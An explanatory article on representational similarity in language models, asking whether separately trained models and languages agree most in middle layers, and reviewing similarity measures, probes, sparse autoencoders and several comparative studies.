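# Do Language Models Agree Most in Their Middle Layers?

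## What does it mean to say that models agree most in their middle layers?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It has a stack of layers, each of which slightly changes the numbers it receives from the layer below. Researchers can record these numbers at any layer, and several groups have concluded from such recordings that the middle layers differ from those at either end. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar numbers, simple classifiers often work well on the numbers, and the numbers inside one model seem to match those inside another best around halfway up the stack. The claim that language models agree most in their middle layers covers all three findings, which rest on different measurements.

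### One sentence on its way through a transformer

Most of these models are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. Suppose the input is "The river froze overnight". A program called a tokenizer splits it into perhaps four tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in the embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers, or vector, for each entry in the vocabulary. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each vector has 2,304 numbers. At this point the vector for "froze" is the same whatever words surround it.

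From here on every token has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of layer $l$ as two additions:

$$x^{\text{mid}}_l = x_{l-1} + \text{Attn}_l(x_{l-1}), \qquad x_l = x^{\text{mid}}_l + \text{FFN}_l(x^{\text{mid}}_l)$$

The attention part, Attn, moves information between tokens. For token $i$, each of its "heads" computes $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$, a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it, where the weights $a_{ij}$ depend on how well the two tokens' vectors match under a learned comparison. So the vector for "froze" can take in information from "river", which comes before it, but not from "overnight", which comes after. The feed-forward part, FFN, takes each token's vector separately, multiplies it by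 one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts first normalise their input, which the equations omit. Gemma-2-2B has 26 such layers. After the last layer, the unembedding layer multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. This gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

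Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector after layer $l$ is the original embedding plus the contributions of all layers up to $l$. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) writes this as $r_{l+1} = r_l + L_{l+1}(r_l)$ and treats the stream as a path, where applying the unembedding early at any point gives token predictions (the "logit lens").

The vectors at layer $l$ are the model's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers usually want a single vector for a whole sentence, so they take either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), which compares 16 models on reasoning problems, uses the last token's vector.

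### Where the middle is

Layer numbers mean little across models because models differ in how many layers they have. The models Usama and Chang compare have between 18 and 80 layers. Layer 12 is two thirds of the way up the 18-layer Gemma-1-2B but less than a third of the way up the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. Researchers therefore usually use relative depth, $l/L$, which is the layer's number divided by the model's number of layers.

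On that scale, "the middle" has to be a range, because one layer is a sixth of the depth of Pythia-70m, a very small research model, and an eightieth of the depth of Llama-3.1-70B. If the middle is loosely defined as a third to two thirds of the way up, it includes layers 2 to 4 of the small model and layers 27 to 53 of the large one. Many studies also sample only some depths (one of Usama and Chang's layer curves has five points), so they can locate a peak only to within the gap between samples.

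Relative depth also assumes that a model with more layers spreads the same sequence of steps over them, which might be false. In one analysis, Usama and Chang avoid this assumption by dividing each model by function, at the first layer where a classifier can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. That layer may be at different relative depths in different models.

### Three claims

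The claim about languages concerns a single model. The test compares the model's vectors for an English sentence and its Turkish translation at each layer. If the two vectors are close at middle depth, and closer than those of unrelated sentences, the representation there is language-agnostic. Meaning then affects the comparison more than language does, though the language may still be identifiable.

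Testing the claim about usefulness also requires only one model. Researchers use each layer's vectors for another task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and see which layer gives the best results.

Cross-model convergence means that two or more separately trained models, given the same sentences, arrange them in the same way, with the same sentences near each other and the same ones far apart.

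A toy example shows how a model can be language-agnostic and useful at some layer without resembling another model there. Two models each place four remarks in a plane: a cheerful and a gloomy one about football, and a cheerful and a gloomy one about tax. Model A puts topic on the first axis at +10 or −10 and mood on the second at +1 or −1. Model B uses ±1 for topic and ±10 for mood. Both give every translation exactly the same vector as the original, so agreement between languages is perfect in each. In both models, one straight line separates the topics without error and another separates the moods, so both are as useful as they could be for these two tasks. But they arrange the same information differently. In A, the nearest neighbour of the cheerful football remark is the gloomy football remark, while in B it is the cheerful tax remark.

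Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that whole networks, too, may have similar outputs but dissimilar representations. Conversely, Usama and Chang found that models with random weights, which had learned nothing, resembled one another more (0.864 on a scale from 0 to 1) than trained models did (0.612). Resemblance between models therefore doesn't prove that they have learned the same thing, or anything at all.

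Convergence is nonetheless the claim on which the most theory depends. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world can be summarized in certain ways that keep the information relevant far away and drop the rest, and that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will come to use roughly those summaries. If that is right, people could hope to find familiar concepts inside a machine that nobody built to have them. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024) concerns neural networks in particular. Usama and Chang describe it as the claim that models with different architectures, objectives and data converge toward a shared statistical model of reality. Both hypotheses predict that different learners reach similar representations, but neither, as stated here, specifies the depth at which models should agree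 most. Whether a peak in the middle layers would support them is a separate question.

### Why raw coordinates cannot be compared

We can't test for convergence by checking whether the 2,304 numbers from one model match the numbers from another, position by position. The lists often differ in length; Gemma-2-9B, for example, has 3,584 numbers per vector. The test also fails for models of equal width because, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior.

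We can change every coordinate in a model's residual stream without changing its behaviour. Suppose we multiply the embedding table by a rotation $Q$, where $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, so that each vector $x$ becomes $xQ$. If we also put $Q^{\top}$ in front of every matrix $W$ through which a layer takes its input, the layer computes $xQQ^{\top}W$, which equals $xW$. We then multiply each layer's output by $Q$ to match the rotated stream and put $Q^{\top}$ in front of the unembedding matrix, which leaves the predictions unchanged. This also works with normalisation once its fixed parts are folded into the neighbouring matrices, because what remains only rescales a vector's length.

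Coordinate 17 of the stream need not mean the same thing in every training run. Two runs start from different random weights, and there is no reason for them to end up with the same orientation. The relation between vectors may survive, however. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Moschella and colleagues in which absolute coordinates varied from run to run while the angles between vectors persisted.

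The problem does not arise when comparing languages within one model. The English and Turkish vectors at a given layer share the same axes, so the angle between them is a fair measure of how similar they are.

### Four measures, and what leaves them unchanged

All the measures below start from two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Each row of $X$ is one model's vector for one input, and the same row of $Y$ is the other model's vector for the same input. Both matrices have $n$ rows, but their widths may differ. We assume the columns are centred, so each has a mean of zero.

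A triangle can be used to test a similarity measure. Let $X$ contain the points (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −2), and let $Y$ contain the same points rotated by 90 degrees about the origin: (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (2, −1). Compared coordinate by coordinate, the two sets look unrelated. Their first coordinates correlate at −0.5, and each point is at a right angle to its partner, as measured from the origin. But both triangles have sides of length $\sqrt{5}$, $\sqrt{8}$ and $\sqrt{17}$, so a sensible measure should treat them as identical.

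Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, does. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks, and in its linear form it is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the triangles the numerator is 76 and each factor below is $\sqrt{76}$, so the score is 1, the maximum. The formula amounts to taking the dot products between all pairs of inputs within each model and asking how well the two tables of dot products line up. Rotating or uniformly enlarging either set of points has no effect on it, and centring removes any shift. Stretching one direction more than another does change it, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted it to. They argued that a network's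 large directions carry meaning, since networks trained from different starting weights develop similar ones.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which came from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, lists each model's $n(n-1)/2$ distances, and correlates the two lists, usually by rank. The triangles have the same three distances, so they score 1. With ordinary Euclidean distance, rotations and shifts leave RSA unchanged. Ranking also removes the effect of overall scale and of any other distortion that keeps the distances in the same order. Klabunde and colleagues note that whether rotation affects RSA depends on the measure used to compare inputs, though people often describe RSA as unaffected by rotation without qualification. The original version used Pearson correlation between vectors, which subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates,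 and that average changes when the axes turn.

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) has two stages. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first apply a singular value decomposition to each matrix and keep only as many directions as it takes to explain 99% of the variance, on the view that the rest is mostly noise. They then look for a weighted combination of the kept directions in $X$ and one in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible, then for a further pair uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations:

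$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_2)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

with $m_1$ and $m_2$ the numbers of directions kept. Raghu and colleagues present the method as unaffected by any affine map, that is, any invertible stretching, shearing or shifting. Kornblith and colleagues qualify this: it holds only if the first stage keeps the same directions before and after the map. Rotation, uniform scaling and shifts are safe.

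Procrustes alignment is the most direct of the four. Find the rotation (reflections count too) that brings one set of points as close as possible to the other, and measure what is left over:

$$\min_{Q}\lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match, and for the triangles it comes to 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that only rotations and reflections leave it unchanged, so researchers usually centre both matrices and scale them to length 1 first. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2.

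The triangle example doesn't distinguish between the measures, but the four remarks about football and tax do. Both models arrange the remarks in the same rectangle but assign them to its corners differently. Every measure here compares the point for each remark in one model with the point for the same remark in the other.

| Measure | Rotated triangle | Models A and B | Changes that leave it the same |
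|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.02 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, ranks) | 1 | 0.5 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift, anything that keeps the order of distances |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 0 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift, noise in the directions it drops |
| Squared Procrustes distance (centred, scaled) | 0 | 1.60 of at most 2 | rotation; scaling and shift through the preparation |

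The SVCCA score of zero is sensitive to the variance threshold. Topic accounts for 99.01% of the variance in model A, so the first stage discards mood there, and in model B it discards topic. At a threshold of 99.5%, it keeps both directions in both models, and the score rises to 1.

The number of inputs also matters. Canonical correlation gives any two triangles a perfect score, because an invertible linear map can turn one set of three centred points into the other. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. For such a measure, Usama and Chang's 800 problems would be too few for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. They use CKA, which stays well defined with fewer inputs than dimensions but is still affected by the shortage,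 and Klabunde and colleagues recommend a bias-corrected version in that case.

The choice of similarity measure matters on real networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of the directions before the difference measured by CKA exceeded that between two training runs with different random seeds. By then, a classifier's accuracy at judging sentiment from that layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed the same threshold at about 85% deleted, when accuracy was 70%. A high CKA therefore shows that the few largest directions match but gives little information about the others.

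Ding and colleagues also mention that CKA and a weighted relative of SVCCA give conflicting results about which layers of different networks are most similar. This is the more worrying result for anyone looking for a peak at middle depth, because the peak's location could be an artifact of the measure. Some studies use other tools, such as information imbalance, a directional score of how well nearest neighbours in one space predict nearness in another, or intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe a cloud of vectors locally.

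### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The classifier in Ding and colleagues' experiment is a probe, the standard tool for testing the claim about usefulness. The researcher leaves the language model unchanged, records a layer's vectors for many labelled inputs, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them. The classifier is often logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a label as $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the layer's vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe's accuracy on new inputs shows how easily one can read the label from that layer. Researchers keep the classifier small because a powerful one might learn to compute the label on its own.

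A model may not use the information that a probe can read from one of its layers. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from a model's vectors whether it would answer a problem correctly. When they removed the directions the probes relied on, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the model's predictions changed, depending on the protocol.

A probe needs someone to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. The motive for it is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The common explanation is that a model has more features to represent than it has neurons, and so spreads each feature over many of them. An SAE rewrites a layer's vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, describe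 the basic form, which in the row-vector notation used above is

$$h = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b), \qquad \hat{x} = hW_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a long list $h$ of feature activations ($\sigma$ here is whatever nonlinear function the designer picks). The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's own row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results to rebuild $x$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ while also pushing most of $h$ to zero for any given input. One can write the whole loss as

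$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda S(h)$$

where $S$ is a penalty that grows as more features become active and $\lambda$ sets its weight, although some designs enforce sparsity in other ways. The SAEs that Lan and colleagues use for the Gemma models have 16,384 features each, several times the width of the layers they describe. With luck, a feature responds to one recognisable concept.

With SAEs, cross-model convergence can also mean similarity between two models' dictionaries. The matrices compared then have features as rows instead of sentences. Sentences are already matched because both models process the same ones, but features must be paired first, since each SAE lists its own in an arbitrary order and some may have no counterpart in the other model. Lan and colleagues therefore run the same text through both models, pair each feature with the one in the other model whose activations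 correlate with it most strongly, and discard pairs that look spurious. They then apply SVCCA and RSA to the decoder weights.

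## Do separately trained models resemble each other most at middle depth?

Researchers compare two models by recording each layer's vectors for the same sentences, then scoring how similar each layer of one model is to each layer of the other. Two models with 32 layers each give a grid of 1,024 scores. "The middle layers agree" could describe either of two patterns in this grid.

In a diagonal pattern, each layer's best match in the other model sits at about the same relative depth, so early layers match early ones, middle match middle, and late match late. In a peak pattern, the two models' middle layers resemble each other more than their early layers or their late layers do. Two invented grids for models A and B show that either pattern can occur without the other.

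| | Diagonal only: B early | B middle | B late | Peak only: B early | B middle | B late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A early | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A middle | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A late | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

On the left, every layer has a clear counterpart, but the middle layers match no better than the early or late ones. On the right, the middle layers match best, but there is no diagonal because A's early layer resembles B's middle layer (0.6) more than B's early layer (0.3). The claim that models agree most in their middle layers requires similarity to peak at middle depth, since a diagonal would show only that different models go through similar stages in a similar order.

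Some studies score only pairs of layers at equal relative depth, which are the cells from top left to bottom right. Those scores can show whether similarity peaks at some depth, but not whether layers at equal depth are more similar than layers at different depths.

### Ranking the neighbours

The most detailed case for a peak comes from Cheng, Doimo and colleagues' *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024). They compared five models from different families: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All five have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so layer numbers are comparable. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, which could end mid-sentence, from each of three text collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a mixed training corpus). They divided the sequences into batches of 10,000 and recorded the last token's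 vector at every layer. When they repeated part of the work with 128-token sequences, they got very similar results.

To compare two sets of vectors they used information imbalance. Take a point $i$ in space A and find its nearest neighbour $j$. Then go to space B, sort all the other points by their distance from $i$, and note the position of $j$ in that list. With $r_{ij}$ for the rank of $j$ as seen from $i$, and $N$ points in all,

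$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

The sum has one rank per point, so it equals $N$ times the average rank, and the whole expression is twice the average rank divided by $N$. With 10,000 sequences, a perfect match gives an average rank of 1 and a score of 0.0002. If A is unrelated to B, the average rank is about 5,000 and the score is about 1. A score of 0.1, the highest that Cheng and colleagues treat as low, means that a sequence's nearest neighbour in one model ranks 500th on average in the other.

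That is far better than chance, but a looser match than "low" might suggest. Because the score is an average, different situations can produce the same one. If nine in ten sequences kept the same nearest neighbour and the rest got random ones, the average rank would again be about 500.

Unlike CKA or RSA, information imbalance can change depending on which representation is used to predict the other. Suppose A is a map of towns and B is a list of the same towns by latitude. Two towns that are close on the map have similar latitudes, so A predicts B well. But two towns at the same latitude may be far apart, so B predicts A poorly. In this sense, A contains the information in B and more.

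### The high-dimensional layers

Cheng and colleagues started from a different observation, about intrinsic dimension. A model's vectors have 4,096 coordinates but don't fill the space those coordinates span. Their intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions they take up locally, which one can estimate from distances alone. If points lie evenly in $d$ dimensions, the number of points within radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, so the radius must grow by a factor of about $2^{1/d}$ to take in twice as many neighbours. That factor is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Cheng and colleagues used an estimator called GRIDE, which takes the ratio between the distances to the $2k$-th and the $k$-th neighbour for every point and finds the $d$ that makes these ratios most likely.

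The estimate depends on $k$ because very close neighbours mostly reflect noise and very distant ones reflect the curvature of the whole cloud of points. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a range in which the estimate was stable, typically around $k = 32$. Halving or doubling $k$ hardly changed the curves.

In all five models, the intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, hundreds of times smaller than 4,096, and it rose to a peak and then fell. In four of the models, the high phase began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. These ranges are roughly 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.7 of total depth, so "middle" is a fair description, although in most models the phase begins well before the middle third. A second rise near the output was smaller than the first, except in OLMo, where it was as high.

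Two controls suggest that the first peak reflects something the models have learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each text collection, which keeps word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low at every layer. In saved checkpoints of Pythia, they found no peak at the start of training and a growing one later. The peak also appeared in a smaller and a larger Pythia model.

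They then computed the information imbalance between the layers of different models. In every pairing, values below 0.1 were concentrated in the region of the grid that compares the high-dimensional layers of one model with those of the other. This is evidence of a peak. The low values form a block, with many layers of one model matching many layers of the other, so the pattern is not a diagonal in the sense above.

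At layer 10, Llama is in its high-dimensional phase, but OPT is still several layers short of its own. A study that compared the two only at equal depth would pair layers at different stages, and might conclude that the models agree less than they do. Layers from different models seem to match when both are in this phase, which usually falls near the middle but sometimes later.

Cheng and colleagues give two caveats. First, low scores also occur outside the high-dimensional block, and in comparisons with OLMo they span a wide range of OLMo's layers, so high dimension may be sufficient for two models to agree without being necessary. Second, the scores are asymmetric. The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, which have the highest intrinsic dimensions, predict the other models' layers better than the other models' layers predict them. Between Pythia and OPT, the scores were very low in both directions,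 which is the study's best evidence that two models have arrived at nearly the same arrangement.

This result depended on the measure too. Linear CKA gave broadly similar results, but Cheng and colleagues could not interpret the results from RSA or from a measure of shared neighbours. They report the shuffled and untrained controls for dimension but not for agreement between models. This gap matters because Usama and Chang found with CKA that untrained models resemble each other more than trained ones do.

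### What probes find in the same layers

Knowing what these layers contain would help explain any agreement between the models there. Cheng and colleagues trained small probes, with one hidden layer of 200 units, on five tasks from a standard set. Two tasks test surface features of a sentence, namely how many tokens it has and which of 1,000 listed words it contains. In the other three, the probe has to tell intact sentences from damaged ones, which have two adjacent words swapped in one task, two clauses swapped in another, and a noun or verb replaced with a random one in the third.

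Accuracy on sentence length began to drop sharply at or just before the start of the high-dimensional phase. Accuracy on word content fell over the first layers and kept falling as the dimension rose, then recovered somewhat after the dimension peaked, perhaps because the model has to return to particular words in order to predict one. Accuracy on the three damage-detection tasks instead reached or came close to its maximum during the phase. In OPT, both the phase and these changes came late, so their matching depth is less likely to be a coincidence. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the probes weren't just memorising.

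Cheng and colleagues dropped five other tasks from the same set. On three of them, probes did so well at every layer that the results could not distinguish between layers. The other two, which rely on automatic grammatical parses, gave results that were hard to interpret. The account of a switch from surface to meaning is therefore based on a selection of the tasks, though the stated reasons for the selection are sensible.

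Linear classifiers were trained on each layer for two practical tasks: telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and toxic comments from harmless ones. Accuracy rose until the high-dimensional phase in the middle layers, then stayed high through the later layers. For these tasks, the later layers were therefore about as useful as the middle ones.

Cheng and colleagues also report that models with an earlier phase predict text better. The rank correlation between the start of the phase and the model's average next-token surprisal was 0.65 ($p = 0.01$). The height of the peak correlated more weakly with surprisal, at −0.46 ($p = 0.09$). Both correlations use 15 points, but these come from only five models with three text collections each, and one of the models, OPT, has a much later phase than the rest, so I would treat the relation as tentative.

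In an earlier study of protein and image models, Valeriani and colleagues found the most meaningful representations where dimension fell to a low after its peak. Entropy measurements in language models also seem to fit badly with a high-dimensional middle. Cheng and colleagues say their results differ from those of Valeriani and colleagues partly because the earlier study averaged the vectors of all tokens instead of taking the last one. This choice also affects agreement between models.

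### Profiles that change with the measurement

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Eight, including BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, which read a text in both directions at once. The other eight are decoders: two versions of GPT-2 and six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Wu and Khosla averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sentence. Most of their results come from the second-to-last layer, but they repeated several experiments across relative depth with three measures: RSA, Procrustes alignment and linear predictivity. The last two fit a map from one model's vectors to the other's and correlate the mapped vectors with the real ones. Procrustes alignment allows only a rotation, while linear predictivity allows any linear map.

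Under RSA, agreement fell with depth, both for a general sample of sentences and for all five classes of controlled sentences, such as paraphrases or sentences with the same grammatical form. Under the two mapping measures, results depended on the sentences. Agreement started high and declined for paraphrases, for sentences that differed only in the people or things named, and for differently worded versions of one task. It started low and rose through the middle layers for sentences with a common grammatical form, and did so to a lesser extent for sentences with a common context and for the general sample.

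The exception was a set of human-written sentences from a neuroscience study by Regev and colleagues. With these, Wu and Khosla found that agreement peaked in the middle of the network. So even within one study, agreement between the same models can be highest near the input or in the middle, depending on which sentences the researchers use.

Because these curves combine encoders and decoders, they are harder to apply to ordinary chatbots, which are decoders. Of the 120 possible pairs of the sixteen models, 64 match an encoder with a decoder, so the average could hide a peak that appears between decoders.

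Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, made a stricter comparison using the Goldfish models, each trained on text in only one language. The nine main models each had 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and they shared no training text, vocabulary or weights. An English and a French model were never trained on translations, so any resemblance between them has to come from the two languages, from what people write about in them, or from the models' shared design.

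To separate these, Zhou and colleagues compared the CKA for translated sentence pairs with the CKA after shuffling the pairs. At the last layer, averaged over 36 language pairs on one test set, CKA was 0.78 for matched pairs and 0.17 for shuffled ones. Shuffling doesn't change the common design, so the gap must come from the match between sentences. The gap wasn't particular to the middle layers, however. For English and French, CKA was roughly flat across depth. For English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic, the gap between matched and shuffled scores was 0.39 to 0.58 at the last layer and 0.41 to 0.59 at the middle one.

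A different test on the same models gave a different profile. Zhou and colleagues fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair of languages on about 4,000 translated sentence pairs. They then rotated each held-out sentence's vector into the other model's space and checked whether its nearest neighbour was the sentence's translation. Without the rotation, it was the translation 0.2% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among roughly a thousand sentences, because the two models' axes are unrelated. With the rotation, the rate was 88.7%.

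These two figures come from the final layer, layer 12, so by themselves they don't show how closely the middle layers match. Zhou and colleagues also fitted a rotation at each of the other layers, and retrieval clearly peaked at middle depth, in layers 6 to 8. It reached 98.1% for English to French at layer 8, 98.7% for English to Russian at layer 6, 97.7% for English to Chinese at layer 8 and 92.2% for English to Arabic at layer 8. For these figures they searched a larger pool that also contained the training sentences. In that pool, the final layer averaged only 77.5% over all pairs.

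CKA and retrieval can differ in this way because CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the vectors vary most, while retrieval depends on which sentences have the closest vectors. An analysis of the errors at layer 8 is consistent with this. The target model's vectors effectively occupied 43 to 67 of the 768 available directions. The rotation's errors were spread over 147 to 246 directions, and about nine tenths of the error lay outside the ten directions in which the target's vectors vary most. Zhou and colleagues also tried more flexible maps, which reproduced the target vectors with a smaller error but retrieved fewer translations (81.4% with an unrestricted linear map and 80.9% with a small neural network), probably because they distort the angles between sentence vectors.

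One comparison by Zhou and colleagues contradicts the idea that agreement peaks in the middle layers. They compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, and the Chinese Goldfish model with a Chinese version of Pythia. All four models have 12 layers and vectors of the same length, and the models in each pair were trained on the same language. Agreement was high at the embeddings, fell in the middle layers and rose again at the end. Zhou and colleagues infer that independently trained models may have similar input and output representations but differ in the processing between them.

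Usama and Chang found the opposite at the embedding layer, where average CKA was 0.000. It rose to 0.944 in the middle layers and fell only slightly, to 0.917, in the deep layers, so the profile is mostly a steep rise followed by a plateau.

| Comparison | Vector for each text | Measure | Where agreement is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, five decoders | last token | information imbalance | the high-dimensional layers, with some low scores elsewhere |
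| Usama and Chang, decoders | last token | CKA | the middle, by a small margin over deep layers |
| Wu and Khosla, general sample | average | RSA | near the input |
| Wu and Khosla, sentences from Regev and colleagues | average | all three measures | the middle |
| Zhou and colleagues, English and French | three kinds of average | CKA | nowhere in particular |
| Zhou and colleagues, different languages | weighted average | retrieval after rotation | layers 6 to 8 of 12 |
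| Zhou and colleagues, same language | weighted average | CKA | the first and last layers |

Much of the disagreement about the early layers may come from the second column, because averaging a sentence's token vectors tends to make early agreement high, while using the last token tends to make it low. At the input, the average depends on which words the sentence contains and not on their order, so two models that give related words related vectors will arrange these averages in similar ways even before the first layer. The last token's vector at the input is the same for every sequence that ends in "the", whatever the sequence is about.

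This may also explain why Usama and Chang's score at the embedding layer is exactly zero. They attribute it to the models' different vocabularies, but even unrelated sets of vectors usually get a CKA somewhat above zero on a finite sample, as the shuffled scores of Zhou and colleagues illustrate. If the prompts all ended in the same few characters, each model would give every problem the same last-token embedding. Centring would turn these identical embeddings into zeros, and the score would be zero however similar the vocabularies were. The steep rise from the embeddings to the middle would then show that the last-token vectors had begun to carry information about the problem, and it would be little evidence of convergence.

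The method of averaging can't fully explain the different results, because Zhou and colleagues found both a flat profile and a peak with the same weighted average. The peak appeared when the measure depended on close neighbours, as it did for Cheng and colleagues. Perhaps models agree at most depths on how texts are broadly arranged, and agree on the finer detail mainly in the middle. But the results of Cheng and colleagues count against this, because linear CKA in their larger models also tended to be high when high-dimensional layers were compared with each other.

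### Does each layer have a counterpart?

In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) looked for the diagonal pattern between Llama-3.2 models (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 models (0.5 and 3 billion). They used 2,552 short texts.

The usual procedure is to take each layer of one model and pick the most similar layer of the other. Each choice is independent of the rest, so many layers may pick the same partner and leave others with none. Shah and Khosla instead solved for all the matches together. For each pair of layers they first computed a cost, which is low if the individual coordinates of one layer behave like those of the other across the texts. They then chose weights $P_{\ell m}$, which state how much of layer $\ell$ in one model goes to layer $m$ in the other, so as to minimise the total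 cost

$$\sum_{\ell, m} C_{\ell m}P_{\ell m}$$

under the condition that every layer on each side carries the same total weight. A layer of a shallow model can divide its weight among several layers of a deeper one, but no layer can drop out.

The resulting weights lay along the diagonal, with early layers matched to early layers and late layers to late ones. Single layers of a shallow model matched runs of neighbouring layers in a deeper one. The method does not require this order, since matching early layers to late ones would satisfy its condition just as well. Matching each layer independently largely removed the pattern, and neither RSA nor linear predictivity showed it.

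Layers at similar depths seem to match only slightly better than layers at different depths. Shah and Khosla used the matches to reconstruct one model's activity from the other's and correlated the result with the real activity. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was 0.531. When they randomly reassigned the layers but kept the best matching of coordinates within each new pair, it was still 0.513. For the two 3-billion-parameter models, the figures were 0.383 and 0.374. The difference was largest for the two Llama models, 0.558 against 0.510. Detecting this diagonal pattern requires a method that balances the whole grid of layer pairs.

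This kind of analysis also can't establish that similarity peaks at middle depth, because it weights every layer equally and the scores Shah and Khosla report are averages over all layers. Their evidence supports the claim that the middle layers of different models match each other, but leaves open whether they match any better than the first or last layers do.

### What the agreement consists of

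Two models could have the same agreement score at an early layer and a middle layer but agree about different things at each. Wu and Khosla tested for this by giving one model an intact sentence and the other an altered version, then measuring how far the agreement fell.

At the second-to-last layer, the RSA between two models was 0.47 when both read intact sentences, 0.44 when one read paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one read the same words in random order. At the first layer, scrambled sentences gave almost as high an RSA as intact ones, and a higher RSA than paraphrases. With increasing depth, the gap between paraphrases and intact sentences narrowed, while scrambled sentences fell further behind through the middle of the network. So early agreement largely reflects which words are present, and by the middle it depends more on how they fit together.

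Reversing who did what to whom, changing the order of two sentences and rearranging an embedded clause all barely reduced agreement. Changing negation, for instance from "nobody is riding" to "a person is riding", reduced it much more, from an RSA of 0.43 to 0.18. This loss was smallest at the first layer, grew through the middle layers and shrank again towards the output. The altered sentences contain some different words, which could account for part of the loss. But that difference is present from the first layer on, so it doesn't easily explain why the loss grows.

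The part of the agreement that depends on negation peaks in the middle layers, even in data where overall agreement declines from the start. A falling RSA curve does not necessarily mean that models converge less on meaning as depth increases. The models may begin with high agreement about vocabulary and lose it faster than they gain agreement about content.

Some agreement has little to do with meaning at any depth. When both models read lists of invented words, their RSA at the second-to-last layer was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words and 0.34 for sentences whose content words were replaced with invented ones. Invented words still differ in length and spelling, and two models may respond similarly to those differences.

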